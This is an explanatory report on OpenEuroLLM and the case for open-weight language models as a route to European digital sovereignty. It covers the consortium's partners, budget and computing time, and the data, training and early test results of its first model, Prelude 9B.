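# OpenEuroLLM and open-source AI models as a strategy for European sovereignty

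## Why open models are said to give Europe control over its AI

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centres that builds open language models for Europe's languages. It began work in February 2025 with money from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and released its first model, Prelude 9B, in early December 2026. In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the European Commission lists the project among its investments in open source, which it regards as a means to technological sovereignty. Digital sovereignty, in its plainest sense, means that a state or bloc can use, run and change the digital technology it relies on without a foreign supplier or government being able to stop it.

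A language model is a program that continues a text. To train one, developers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the program predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts numbers in the program to make the correct tokens more probable. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and the "9B" in Prelude's name means it has nine billion of them. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers add that training afterwards if they want a chatbot.

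Everything the model has learned is stored in a file of numbers called weights. At two bytes per weight, nine billion weights take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. Anyone with a copy of the file and the chips to run it can use the model without paying to train it again.

### Degrees of openness

Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. Other companies release the weights. Because developers had been calling very different things "open", the digital ministers of the G7 agreed in May 2026 on a non-binding set of names for released models. The table lists their four levels, with closed models added at the top.

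| Degree | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | The company keeps them | The company keeps it | The company keeps it |
| Weights Available | Free download, but the licence restricts use | Code to run the model | No requirement |
| Open Weights | Free download under an open-source licence | Code to run the model | No requirement |
| Open Source AI | As above | Code to run and to train the model | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; then a detailed description |
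| Open Source AI with Open Data | As above | As above | All of it |

In everyday use, "open-weight" covers any model whose weights people can download, whatever else the developer publishes. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records.

There is disagreement about whether developers of open-source AI must release their training data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, requires them to publish the weights, the complete code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to release all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the law often lets developers train on material, such as medical records, that it forbids them to pass on. It adds that developers must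 share any data that others may lawfully reshare. Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of the company Lightning AI, told BigDATAwire (2024) that the definition should have required open data. The G7 ministers kept OSI's exception but limited it to cases where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

Open weights give Europe partial control over a model. European organisations can run the model and retrain it for a new task, but with the weights alone they cannot find out what data it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

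### The argument and the people who make it

An organisation that holds a model's weights depends less on the supplier than one that rents access. If a ministry sends its documents to a model on an American company's servers, the company can raise the price, replace the model with one that behaves differently, or close the account, and the American government may be able to order it to do so. If the ministry downloads the weights instead, the developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot delete the ministry's copy. The ministry can run that copy on its own machines without sending documents elsewhere. It can also inspect the model and adapt it by training it further on material such as Estonian court rulings.

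Each step of the argument holds only under a condition. A "Weights Available" licence may exclude certain countries or uses, so someone can have a working copy of a model but no right to use it. Without the training data, users can inspect only the model's behaviour and its internal numbers. Only small models are easy to run locally. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes and needs a cluster of data-centre chips. The conclusion is also limited to less dependence on the model's supplier and does not extend to other suppliers.

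On 13 November 2025, Mozilla and 44 other organisations, including the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the French developer Mistral AI, wrote to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Commission President von der Leyen. Their core claim, in OSI's *Open letter* (2025), is that "closed systems create dependency, open systems create capacity". The signatories expect four benefits: less lock-in to one vendor, faster work for European firms that can reuse each other's components, influence over global standards, and better protection for Europe's languages and cultures. They ask governments to buy open technology, fund its development and upkeep, reserve time on public computers for it, release public data and train people to use it. Four of these five requests would be unnecessary if having a model's files were enough to control it. Some signatories sell open technology and would gain from the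 purchases.

The Commission adopted much of this reasoning in its Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026. The package contains an open-source strategy as well as proposals for a Chips Act 2.0 and a Cloud and AI Development Act. The strategy's premise is that the EU spends €264 billion a year, mostly on proprietary American IT products and services. For AI, the Commission promises to promote open-source models through its research calls and tenders, and to prioritise an open software stack for the EU's public AI computing centres. Its definition of open source covers the licence and source code of software, but does not specify how much of a model's training data the developer must publish.

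The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was pleased with the EU's "Tech Sovereignty" package but had reservations. *OSI welcomes the European Union's "Tech Sovereignty" package* notes that OSI had asked for a ban on public tender specifications that only one proprietary product can meet, but the Commission offers guidelines instead. It adds that much depends on laws the European Parliament has yet to pass. April, a French free-software association, is blunter in *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026), which says the Commission refuses to give free software any binding priority. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) also says success depends on binding rules and long-term funding.

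The Commission's text contains two goals for Europe. The first is self-sufficiency, which it describes as "progressing towards a full European technology stack", from chips to applications. The second is freedom to switch, which requires enough suppliers, and enough compatibility between them, that customers can "choose, switch and scale" without ruinous cost. Europe could achieve either goal without the other. If it made everything itself but had only one domestic vendor, its customers could not switch, whereas they could if it imported everything from five rival countries. Open weights directly affect the ability to switch but only indirectly affect self-sufficiency, and much of the disagreement over them comes from people arguing about different goals.

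### Foreign chips and foreign clouds

AI models depend on chips and cloud infrastructure, and Europe is weak in both. By the Commission's figures, the EU produces about 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends on the United States and East Asia for AI chips. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at 5–6%, against roughly 75% for the United States. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude also relies on foreign chips, a foreign architecture and foreign datasets, and one of the consortium's lead partners has an American owner.

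If sovereignty means self-sufficiency, this objection is right. The Commission in effect concedes it by proposing the chips and cloud laws in the same package. The advanced chip plant it has in mind might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033, and European models will run on imported hardware at least until then.

Open models do more to protect the freedom to switch suppliers. Chips already in a European data centre keep working if the seller refuses the next order, so the buyer has years to find another supplier. Renting cloud servers is riskier, because a ministry that keeps its downloaded weights on an American company's servers gives that company the power to cut off its access. But the ministry can copy the weights to another provider the same week, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. The move requires a European provider with spare capacity, and there are not many,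 judging by the figures above. One public alternative is EuroHPC, the joint European body that funds supercomputers and allocates time on them. Its 19 AI Factories, centres that offer shared computing and data, are gradually opening.

### Ageing weights

A downloaded model stays the same while the field advances. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI capability. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on that date, with a score of 337 against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

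Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with secret ones. That difference is a reason for some caution about the shorter figures, since developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions they have seen. All of these comparisons also exclude anything closed laboratories have built but not released.

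How much a lag of some months matters depends on the task. A model that sorts incoming letters in Slovene well enough today will still do so in three years, whereas one that has to find security holes before attackers do may be inadequate within months. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, open models make a task cheap once they can do it, but the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the open ones are always catching up. CFG accepts that closed models will probably remain better for many purposes, and advises governments against mandating open ones where they are materially inferior. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* concludes instead that Europe can lead in multilingual and industry-specific models without competing exclusively to build the largest.

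Neither response fully answers the objection, because lasting control requires a continuing supply of new weights, which costs money every year. Full openness reduces that cost, since another team can continue the work from the existing data and code, but it doesn't eliminate it. The Commission admits that the €800 million it has allocated to open source in the current budget period, which includes OpenEuroLLM's share, lacks a strategic focus on sustaining projects over the long term. For the whole open-source strategy, it now foresees €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years, compared with an estimated €120 billion of additional investment for semiconductors.

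### Why not use Chinese weights?

If control comes from holding a model's weights, it should not matter where the model was trained, and Europe could use existing open models instead of paying to train its own. The best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, nearly twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. CFG puts Mistral, Europe's leading developer, 6–12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems.

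CFG replies that uncritical adoption of Chinese models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". That is true of future models, but neither Beijing nor Washington can delete a model already stored on a European disk. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, and does not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps. The draft's criteria include training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten most capable models, according to 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (roughly, "What the 'Chinese AI ban' is about"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated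 with China's state broadcaster. New open releases would receive licences almost automatically, according to the commentary. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, so a successor of that size would presumably need a licence.

So far the system has let models through. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites the same account's report that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the interim registration for open release and overseas licensing. But the government could stop issuing these licences, even though they are now automatic. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The draft supervises access that nobody can take back, but not access that a supplier can later cut off. The European argument rests on the same distinction.

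The objection is therefore partly right, because the case for open weights does not by itself justify training models in Europe. That takes further arguments. One is that foreign weights may no longer be available someday, and Europe could not replace them quickly without trained teams and working code. Another is that foreign developers have little reason to serve Maltese or Latvian well. A third is that users have less reason to trust a model with open weights if its training data is closed, because they can't be sure what it learned or from whom. None of these arguments requires Europe to give up Chinese models in the meantime. If the goal is freedom to switch, the sensible course may be to use the best weights available from anywhere while keeping the ability to train models in Europe. Only the goal of self-sufficiency rules this out.

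### Releases that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, copies spread beyond anyone's control, which protects a European ministry from its supplier but also keeps the developer from stopping criminals who use the model. CFG reports that thousands of versions with the safety training deliberately removed are already free to download. Removing that training takes little skill or money. If a model turns out to help people break into hospital networks, its developer can publish a safer one but cannot withdraw the old one. This objection applies to both kinds of sovereignty, because neither a bloc that made every layer itself nor one with a dozen suppliers could recall a model.

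CFG proposes that Europe pair openness with safety work rather than keep its models closed. Developers would release weights under a tiered system, with few restrictions on low-risk models and stronger evidence of safety required for more capable ones. Public AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds. Researchers with verified credentials could get access to models too risky for general release. Public money would fund safeguards that survive tampering, monitoring of AI incidents, and defences for companies and critical infrastructure. Public buyers, who spend about €2 trillion a year in the EU, would favour European open-weight developers where control matters most, such as in cybersecurity and public services.

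The technical part is the least certain. CFG concedes that tamper-resistant models are at an early stage and may not hold up against a determined attacker. The tiers are limited because they would bind European developers, while the most capable open weights come from China. A nine-billion-parameter model for European languages would probably sit in the lowest tier anyway. Europe would need to spend on monitoring and defence no matter who published a dangerous model, even if it never released open weights again.

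## The OpenEuroLLM consortium: its partners, its money and its critics

A downloaded model becomes outdated, so lasting control requires people in Europe who keep training new ones. OpenEuroLLM is one of the European Commission's attempts to fund this work, and its first two years give some idea of how well public grants suit it.

### From a call for proposals to a consortium

The European Commission opened the competition for the funding on 29 February 2024, under rules set out in its *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024). The Commission wanted an open-source language model that covered all the EU's official languages and that European firms, especially small ones, could adapt to their own needs. The winners would have to publish the weights, the algorithms and anonymised training data. The Commission wrote that easy, long-term access to such models "would ensure European sovereignty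 in this area".

The call's detailed conditions fit that aim less well. For this topic, the Commission dropped the scoring criterion on how far a proposal would secure the Union's digital supply chain. It also wanted a European entity free of foreign control to license the model to European users who met certain conditions. Under the terminology G7 ministers later agreed, a model with such a licence would count only as "Weights Available". The consortium has instead released Prelude under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone in the world use it.

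Organisations had three months to apply. Five days after the call opened, they could pitch online for partners at an event described in the European Commission's *Info session*. Most members of the winning team had already worked together in High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), an EU project with a budget of €6 million. *AI’s English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage* (Meyer, 2025) reports that HPLT's organisers originally planned to deliver models, but after ChatGPT changed the field, they switched to building a large dataset for training multilingual models.

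OpenEuroLLM took over that dataset and the legal work behind it. Jan Hajič, the computational linguist at Charles University in Prague who coordinates the project, told Meyer that the HPLT team had already dealt with copyright and most privacy questions. The team's software deletes people's names from the text, though Hajič conceded it may miss some. Some of OpenEuroLLM's experience in training models came from Silo AI, a Finnish company that had already built open multilingual models.

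Work began on 1 February 2025, eleven months after the call opened, and the first model, Prelude, followed 22 months later. The whole process took 33 months. In this field, the best open-weight model can fall a month further behind every month.

### Who does what

The table follows Charles University's list of the partners.

| Kind | Partners |
|---|---|
| Universities and research organisations | Charles University (Czechia); ALT-EDIC (France); Eindhoven University of Technology (Netherlands); ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Fraunhofer IAIS, Research Center Jülich and University of Tübingen (Germany); AI Sweden; universities of Helsinki and Turku (Finland); University of Oslo (Norway) |
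| Companies | AMD Silo AI (Finland); Aleph Alpha and ellamind (Germany); LightOn (France); Prompsit (Spain) |
| EuroHPC centres | Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Spain); Cineca (Italy); CSC (Finland); SURF (Netherlands) |

Charles University coordinates the consortium and AMD Silo AI co-leads it. Sampo Pyysalo of the University of Turku is the technical lead, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). The supercomputing centres contribute expertise and a quick start on their own machines. In the June 2025 talk *OpenEuroLLM*, Hajič (2025) counted five of them, presumably including Jülich. The Tübingen AI Center's *Open-Source Large Language Models for Transparent AI in Europe* lists the Tübingen centre's tasks as training, evaluation, building a community of users and coordinating an international advisory board.

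Aleph Alpha's main job was to build tests. Most tests in smaller languages are machine translations from English, so they contain translation errors and keep the English subject matter. A model can do well on them while knowing little about the country where the language is spoken. The consortium wants tests that people have translated or checked in every language, which Hajič listed as a longer-term goal in June 2025.

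The partners come from nine countries, and Czechia is the only one that joined the EU in 2004 or later. No university or company from Poland, the Baltic states, Romania or Bulgaria is a partner, although the models are meant to serve those countries' languages too. ALT-EDIC, a body that EU member states set up to pool their work on language technology, partly makes up for their absence.

OpenEuroLLM builds general models, and a sister project called LLMs4EU, coordinated by ALT-EDIC, is supposed to adapt them for use. OpenAIRE's *LLMs4Europe Launches* (2025) reports that LLMs4EU has over 70 partners and covers energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science. The Commission funded both projects through the same call, so they started within weeks of each other, and it capped both at 36 months, barring extensions. LLMs4EU had therefore been running for at least 20 months before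 OpenEuroLLM gave it an official model to adapt. The call allowed it to work on other open models in the meantime, but it will have little time left for OpenEuroLLM's larger models.

### The budget

OpenEuroLLM has a total budget of €37.4 million. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists the EU's share as €20.65 million, from the Digital Europe Programme. The partners and their national funders have to provide the remaining €16.75 million or so, because the Commission paid only 50% of costs, or 75% for small firms. The Czech education ministry provides Charles University's co-funding, and companies such as Aleph Alpha and Silo AI contribute their researchers' time.

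An equal split of the €37.4 million among 20 partners would give each €1.87 million, or about €620,000 a year over the project's three years. That is enough for perhaps half a dozen researchers with their overheads. The real shares will differ, but few partners can fund a large team on this money alone.

Several other figures are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
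|---|---|
| €20.65 million | The EU's grant to OpenEuroLLM |
| €25 million | The most the Commission had set aside for this topic |
| €37.4 million | OpenEuroLLM's total budget |
| €52 million | The budget according to Peter Sarlin, then its co-leader |
| €54 million | The Commission's whole call, with four topics |
| About €80 million | OpenEuroLLM, LLMs4EU and a small coordination project together |

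heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* sets the €37.4 million beside the €54 million in the tender documents, which makes it look as if the project had lost a third of its money. But the €54 million also covered LLMs4EU, the coordination project and research on magnetic resonance imaging. The real shortfall against the Commission's plan was a little over €4 million.

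The €52 million figure comes from TNW's *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025), which quotes Sarlin, a co-founder of Silo AI, but gives no breakdown. Computing time cannot explain the difference from the Commission's figure, because Sarlin counted it separately and said it might be worth more than the cash. The Commission's figure is safer to use because the Commission pays the grant.

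### Is it enough?

Meyer calls the budget "a pittance" beside the first $100 billion of Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. That sum is about 2,600 times as large. heise online compares the budget with Stargate's full $500 billion, but adds that Stargate's backers may not have the money and that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained strong models for far less.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Stargate's billions pay for buildings and chips, whereas OpenEuroLLM's budget pays mostly for work, and EuroHPC bought the supercomputers separately. Sarlin defended the project along these lines in TNW, pointing to the computing commitment and to the project's modest purpose. Sarlin said OpenEuroLLM was trying to give European companies models they could adapt and own, rather than to make a general-purpose chatbot.

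The strength of this defence depends on how much computing time the project gets. The EU had awarded it a seal for strategic technologies that brings privileged access to supercomputers, but it started without a guaranteed supply. In the first year the partners had to use time left over from earlier projects and compete in EuroHPC's ordinary calls. By June 2025 they had won 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo in Italy and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. In December 2025 EuroHPC granted them more than 10 million GPU-hours across LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. OpenEuroLLM says no AI project had previously received such strategic access at several centres.

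Ten million GPU-hours would run a thousand GPUs for almost 14 months. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour, they would cost €20 million, about as much as the EU's whole cash grant. All the hours up to December 2025 would cost roughly €29 million at that price. This is a large addition to the budget, but for the computing to be worth more than €52 million, as Sarlin suggested it might be, the price would have to be over €3.50 an hour or the project would need further grants of computing time.

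Computing hours split across four supercomputers are also less useful to a developer than the same number on one, because the machines have different chips and software and a single large training run normally stays on one of them. The partners spent part of their first year on software that works across several clusters, so that they would not depend on any one.

Hajič has since conceded the main point, naming "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a remaining challenge in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published in March, three months after the big allocation. The same announcement says the project will need more computing than its strategic allocation provides. So Sarlin was right that a European model does not need a budget like Stargate's, but the public computing that was supposed to make up for the small budget has fallen short. The partners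 can hardly buy more computing themselves, since another ten million hours at commercial prices would use up more than half of the total budget.

This shortage matters more for sovereignty than the headline budget. No foreign government can make EuroHPC cut the project off, but the consortium shares EuroHPC's machines with the rest of European science. It has to apply for each block of computing time, so it cannot plan a model the way a company with its own data centre can.

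### Twenty partners

Critics of the consortium's structure worry that its 20 organisations will work toward different goals. Meyer put this to Yasser Jadidi, then chief research officer at Aleph Alpha, who answered that open-source projects often have many participants without this causing problems. The analogy is weak because a typical open-source project has a small core team that decides which contributions to accept, and contributors come and go. Partners in an EU grant have agreed tasks and budgets for three years, and the coordinator cannot easily replace a slow one.

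The Commission required only four independent applicants from three countries, but OpenEuroLLM assembled 20. Its size has some advantages, since the partners include speakers of many languages and the operators of the machines. Hajič called building a model "within a large consortium" a challenging task and thanked "especially the core partners", which suggests that a smaller group does much of the work.

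OpenEuroLLM may also duplicate other European projects, although Sarlin presented it as "one focused effort, rather than having many small, fragmented projects". In November 2024 OpenGPT-X, a project whose members overlap heavily with OpenEuroLLM's, had already published Teuken-7B, a model for the EU's 24 official languages. A separate team, which includes the University of Edinburgh and the translation company Unbabel, trains a family of multilingual European models called EuroLLM. A company could easily confuse that name with OpenEuroLLM and download the wrong model.

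The OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM teams appear to get along better than their similar names suggest. Hajič listed EuroLLM as an informal partner in June 2025. By March 2026 the two projects had jointly produced a large dataset of synthetic (software-generated) text for languages with too little writing on the web. The University of Edinburgh mentions OpenEuroLLM as a fellow initiative in its announcement of a newer EuroLLM model. OpenEuroLLM has also put a catalogue of training data on several supercomputers so that other teams don't have to collect and store the same texts again. Duplication is most wasteful in data work. Two separate training runs can be worthwhile if the teams try different methods and publish the results, although both runs draw on the same scarce public computing.

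A merger would have been difficult under the funding rules. Only organisations in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or another country associated with Digital Europe could receive money. Britain was not associated, so Edinburgh could not have received any of the grant. Switzerland was not associated at the time of the call either, which excluded the Swiss institutes behind Apertus, another open multilingual model. The rule makes sense if the programme aims at self-sufficiency within the Union, but it excludes some of the most useful partners nearby if the aim is a wider choice of suppliers.

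Mistral is also absent, although the rules did not exclude it. The obligation to publish training data, which Mistral keeps private, may have deterred it, and the grant was small for a company of its kind. Its absence leaves the EU's flagship open project without the European firm that has the most experience of training large models.

### The schedule

In February 2025 organisers and participants told Meyer that they might deliver an intermediate model within a year. By March 2026 they had a set of research models with two billion parameters. They used some to compare languages and others to find out how much text in each language a training mix should contain. These models are useful for planning a bigger one, but a ministry would not deploy them.

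In March 2026 the consortium said it was looking to release a model with eight billion parameters "by next summer", which most naturally meant the summer of 2026. This was probably Prelude, which has nine billion parameters. Prelude was still training in July, according to OpenEuroLLM's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It came out in early December.

A delay of a few months is mild for a project of this kind, and the remaining work will be a better test of the consortium. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* promises that a version that follows instructions will be released within weeks. The partners have yet to release the larger model, for which they have reserved the strategic computing time, and new versions of Poro, an existing model family. The three-year project ends in January 2028, which leaves under 14 months for the models that the grant was mainly meant to produce. At the last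 public count, the partners still did not have enough computing time for the final models.

### Owners in America and Canada

Silo AI, the project's co-leader, was an independent Finnish company when applications closed on 29 May 2024. The American chipmaker AMD announced in July that it would buy Silo AI for $665 million and completed the purchase on 12 August, according to TNW (2026), before work on the project started.

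The Commission's rules barred organisations controlled by a country outside the programme unless they gave guarantees to protect the security interests of the Union and its members. Silo AI's Finnish entity is on the EU's list of beneficiaries, so it presumably gave these guarantees.

The risk to Prelude itself is small. AMD cannot withdraw a model that anyone may copy under Apache 2.0, and the partners trained it on an Italian supercomputer, with a Finnish university leading the technical work. AMD also has little reason to obstruct the project. It bought Silo AI to strengthen its AI software, and open models that run well on its chips help it sell those chips. LUMI already runs on AMD hardware.

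AMD could move Silo AI's engineers to other work whenever its priorities change, and the US government could restrict what Silo AI does as an American company's subsidiary. Neither has happened, but either could disrupt work on the consortium's next model. What the consortium has already published would not be affected.

Skilled people can also leave without a foreign government being involved. Sarlin and another Silo AI founder have since started Qutwo, a Helsinki company that makes software for combining AI with quantum computing. It launched in February 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation months after launch* (2026). Quantum Computing Report describes Sarlin as Silo AI's former chief executive. The consortium's March 2026 announcement names AMD Silo AI as co-leader but no longer mentions Sarlin.

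Aleph Alpha is also changing hands. In April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a partnership with it, backed by a promised $600 million from Schwarz Group, a major Aleph Alpha shareholder (Fortune, 2026). Aleph Alpha had already given up competing to build large language models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The two companies signed a merger agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The merged firm will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants*).

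If the deal goes through, two of the consortium's five companies will belong to groups headquartered in North America. Aleph Alpha's work building tests is easier to hand over than Silo AI's part, because other partners already work on evaluation and anyone can reuse public tests.

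## Prelude 9B, the consortium's first model

Prelude 9B is a text-only base model meant for developers who will train it further. OpenEuroLLM advises against using it as a chatbot or for high-stakes decisions. The model's value to European sovereignty therefore depends on what those developers can build from it, and on how much of the work Europeans could repeat if foreign suppliers stopped helping.

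### Choosing the text

A full training run is too expensive to repeat with different data, so the consortium first compared datasets on small models. OpenEuroLLM (2025) trained models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on different public collections. Those trained on Nemotron-CC HQ, a collection from the American chipmaker Nvidia, consistently scored best, followed by those trained on two other English collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. According to LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, a fuller account of the experiments, Nemotron-CC HQ mixes real and synthetic text. To compare languages, OpenEuroLLM (2025) also released models of 2.15 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from HPLT, the European web collection that the consortium inherited.

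The consortium trained Prelude on both Nemotron-CC and DCLM. It added HPLT 3.0, text from PDF files (FinePDFs), program code (Starcoder), two mathematics collections (MegaMath and FineMath), and Olmo-mix, the training data of an American open model.

The consortium then had to decide how much of the text should be English. OpenEuroLLM's list of models on Hugging Face includes two nine-billion-parameter trials labelled "80-20" and "60-40", which presumably refer to the shares of English and of everything else. The final mix is 80% English, mathematics and code, and 20% other languages.

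That leaves two trillion of the ten trillion training tokens for about 35 other languages, or some 57 billion each on average. (The consortium gives the total number of languages as 35 in its announcement and 36 on its project page.) Prelude's tokenizer needs roughly two tokens per word, so 57 billion tokens are about 27 billion words, as many as in 270,000 long novels. That is plenty for learning a language's grammar, but it is only 0.6% of the training text, so the model must learn most of its facts and reasoning in English and apply them in the other languages. Multilingual models do this to a considerable degree, but they can't transfer what nobody has written in English, such as the details of Slovenian building rules.

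The average also hides large differences between languages, since the web holds far more German than Maltese. Prelude covers every official EU language, but OpenEuroLLM itself warns that the model performs best in languages with a lot of text, and that fluent output may still be wrong.

### Making text for smaller languages

To address the shortage, the consortium started MultiSynt in May 2025 with the team behind EuroLLM. OpenEuroLLM (2025) explains that collecting more existing text could not fill the gap for most European languages, so the two teams set out to generate new text. The part of MultiSynt in Prelude's data is labeled "MT", which probably stands for machine translation.

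EuroHPC JU reports that MultiSynt has multiplied the data available for many smaller languages. Training on this data brought large gains on multilingual tests and could let a model match a baseline with 75% less computing, which would be valuable to a consortium short of computing time.

A Latvian translation of an American web page teaches the model Latvian but contains little about Latvia, and good scores on translated tests can hide this gap in the model's knowledge.

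The consortium releases its training data under Apache 2.0, but a licence on a collection of web pages cannot settle the copyright of the people who wrote them.

### The training run

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Tokenizers built mainly for English cut words in other languages into many small pieces, which makes those languages slower and more expensive to process. The consortium built its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. It used 2.12 tokens per word on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages, compared with 2.31 for a version with half the vocabulary, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026).

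That is a saving of 8%, but the larger vocabulary takes up more of the model's parameters. The model stores two lists of numbers for every piece in the vocabulary, one for reading and one for writing. These lists take up 2.15 billion of Prelude's 9.1 billion parameters, by the figures on OpenEuroLLM's page for the unfinished model. Halving the vocabulary would have freed about a billion parameters for the rest of the network. The comparison is also only with a smaller version of the same tokenizer, so it doesn't show how much better the tokenizer handles Finnish than a Chinese or American one would.

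The main run used 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo and took 1,192,093 steps, each processing about 8.4 million tokens. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, rose over the first 4,000 steps, stayed constant until four-fifths of the run was over, and then fell steadily for the last two trillion tokens. A high rate helps a model learn quickly, but it has to be lowered at the end for the weights to settle.

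The consortium has published the model as it stood just before the learning rate began to fall, along with many earlier versions, called checkpoints. Other developers can start from that version and run the final phase of training themselves. An Estonian university, for example, can use more Estonian text in that phase without repeating the first eight trillion tokens.

For most of the training run, the model processed only 4,096 tokens at a time, about 2,000 words. The consortium later extended this context to 256,000 tokens, enough for a thick book. The model represents a token's position by rotating lists of numbers, and slower rotations keep distant positions distinguishable. The base value, which slows the rotations as it increases, was 100,000 in the initial run and is 64 million in a long-context checkpoint whose settings FriendliAI lists.

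Processing long documents also takes more hardware. Prelude's weights fit on one good graphics card, but at the full 256,000 tokens, the intermediate results it keeps in memory take up about another 39 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights. GeekRadar also points out that a model that accepts a long document may still fail to find a detail in it.

### What the computing cost

A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Prelude:

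6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

The chips are Nvidia A100s. A standard A100 can perform at most 312 trillion of these operations per second, but large training runs usually achieve well under the maximum. At an assumed 40% of the maximum, the run takes 1.2 million GPU-hours, or 49 days on 1,024 GPUs. At 30% it takes 1.6 million GPU-hours, and at 50% about one million. The consortium's public training log records the run's speed, so anyone can calculate the actual percentage. These estimates exclude restarts, trial runs and the context extension.

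At an assumed €2 per GPU-hour, the same price used for the consortium's computing grants above, 1.2 million GPU-hours cost €2.4 million. This is about an eighth of EuroHPC's December 2025 strategic allocation and about 6% of the consortium's total budget.

Adapting the model is far cheaper. If the Estonian university ran its own final phase on 100 billion tokens, it would need about 12,000 GPU-hours, or €24,000 at the same price. Without the published checkpoint, it would first need to raise millions of euros. Full openness therefore affects who can afford a model in their own language.

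These sums support Sarlin's argument that a useful European model does not need a budget like Stargate's. OpenEuroLLM's whole budget, including salaries, failed experiments and synthetic data, is a small fraction of a billion. But part of the saving comes from work that others paid for. Nvidia and several American research groups had already filtered the English web, and the Chinese company Alibaba had already tested the architecture. Europe would pay more for a comparable model if such groups stopped publishing.

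Prelude's low cost is also a poor guide to the cost of the best models. One threshold in China's proposed export controls is 10²⁶ operations, about 180 times the number used to train Prelude. A training run of that size would take 25 years on the same 1,024 chips. Using more A100s would shorten the run, but it would still cost roughly €440 million at €2 per chip-hour. Newer chips would lower the cost, but this estimate covers only a single run, not the experiments before it or the extensive training that turns a base model into a capable assistant. Europe may therefore be unable to afford a model that competes with Claude Fable 5.2, even though it can afford many like Prelude.

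### How good it is

OpenEuroLLM's announcement describes the test results in words and links to the scores. It ranks Prelude "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on multilingual tests and calls it broadly competitive with other fully open models of similar size on English tests. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B: Europas offenes Basismodell ist da* (2026), an article on a German technology site, also interprets the charts on the model's page.

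| Tests | Prelude's result | Overlap with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| English | About level with fully open models of its size | The consortium checked |
| Multilingual average | About level with Qwen3.5 9B | The announcement mentions no check |
| German average | Ahead of EuroLLM 1.5 9B, Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B; clearly behind Qwen3.5 9B | No explicit check |

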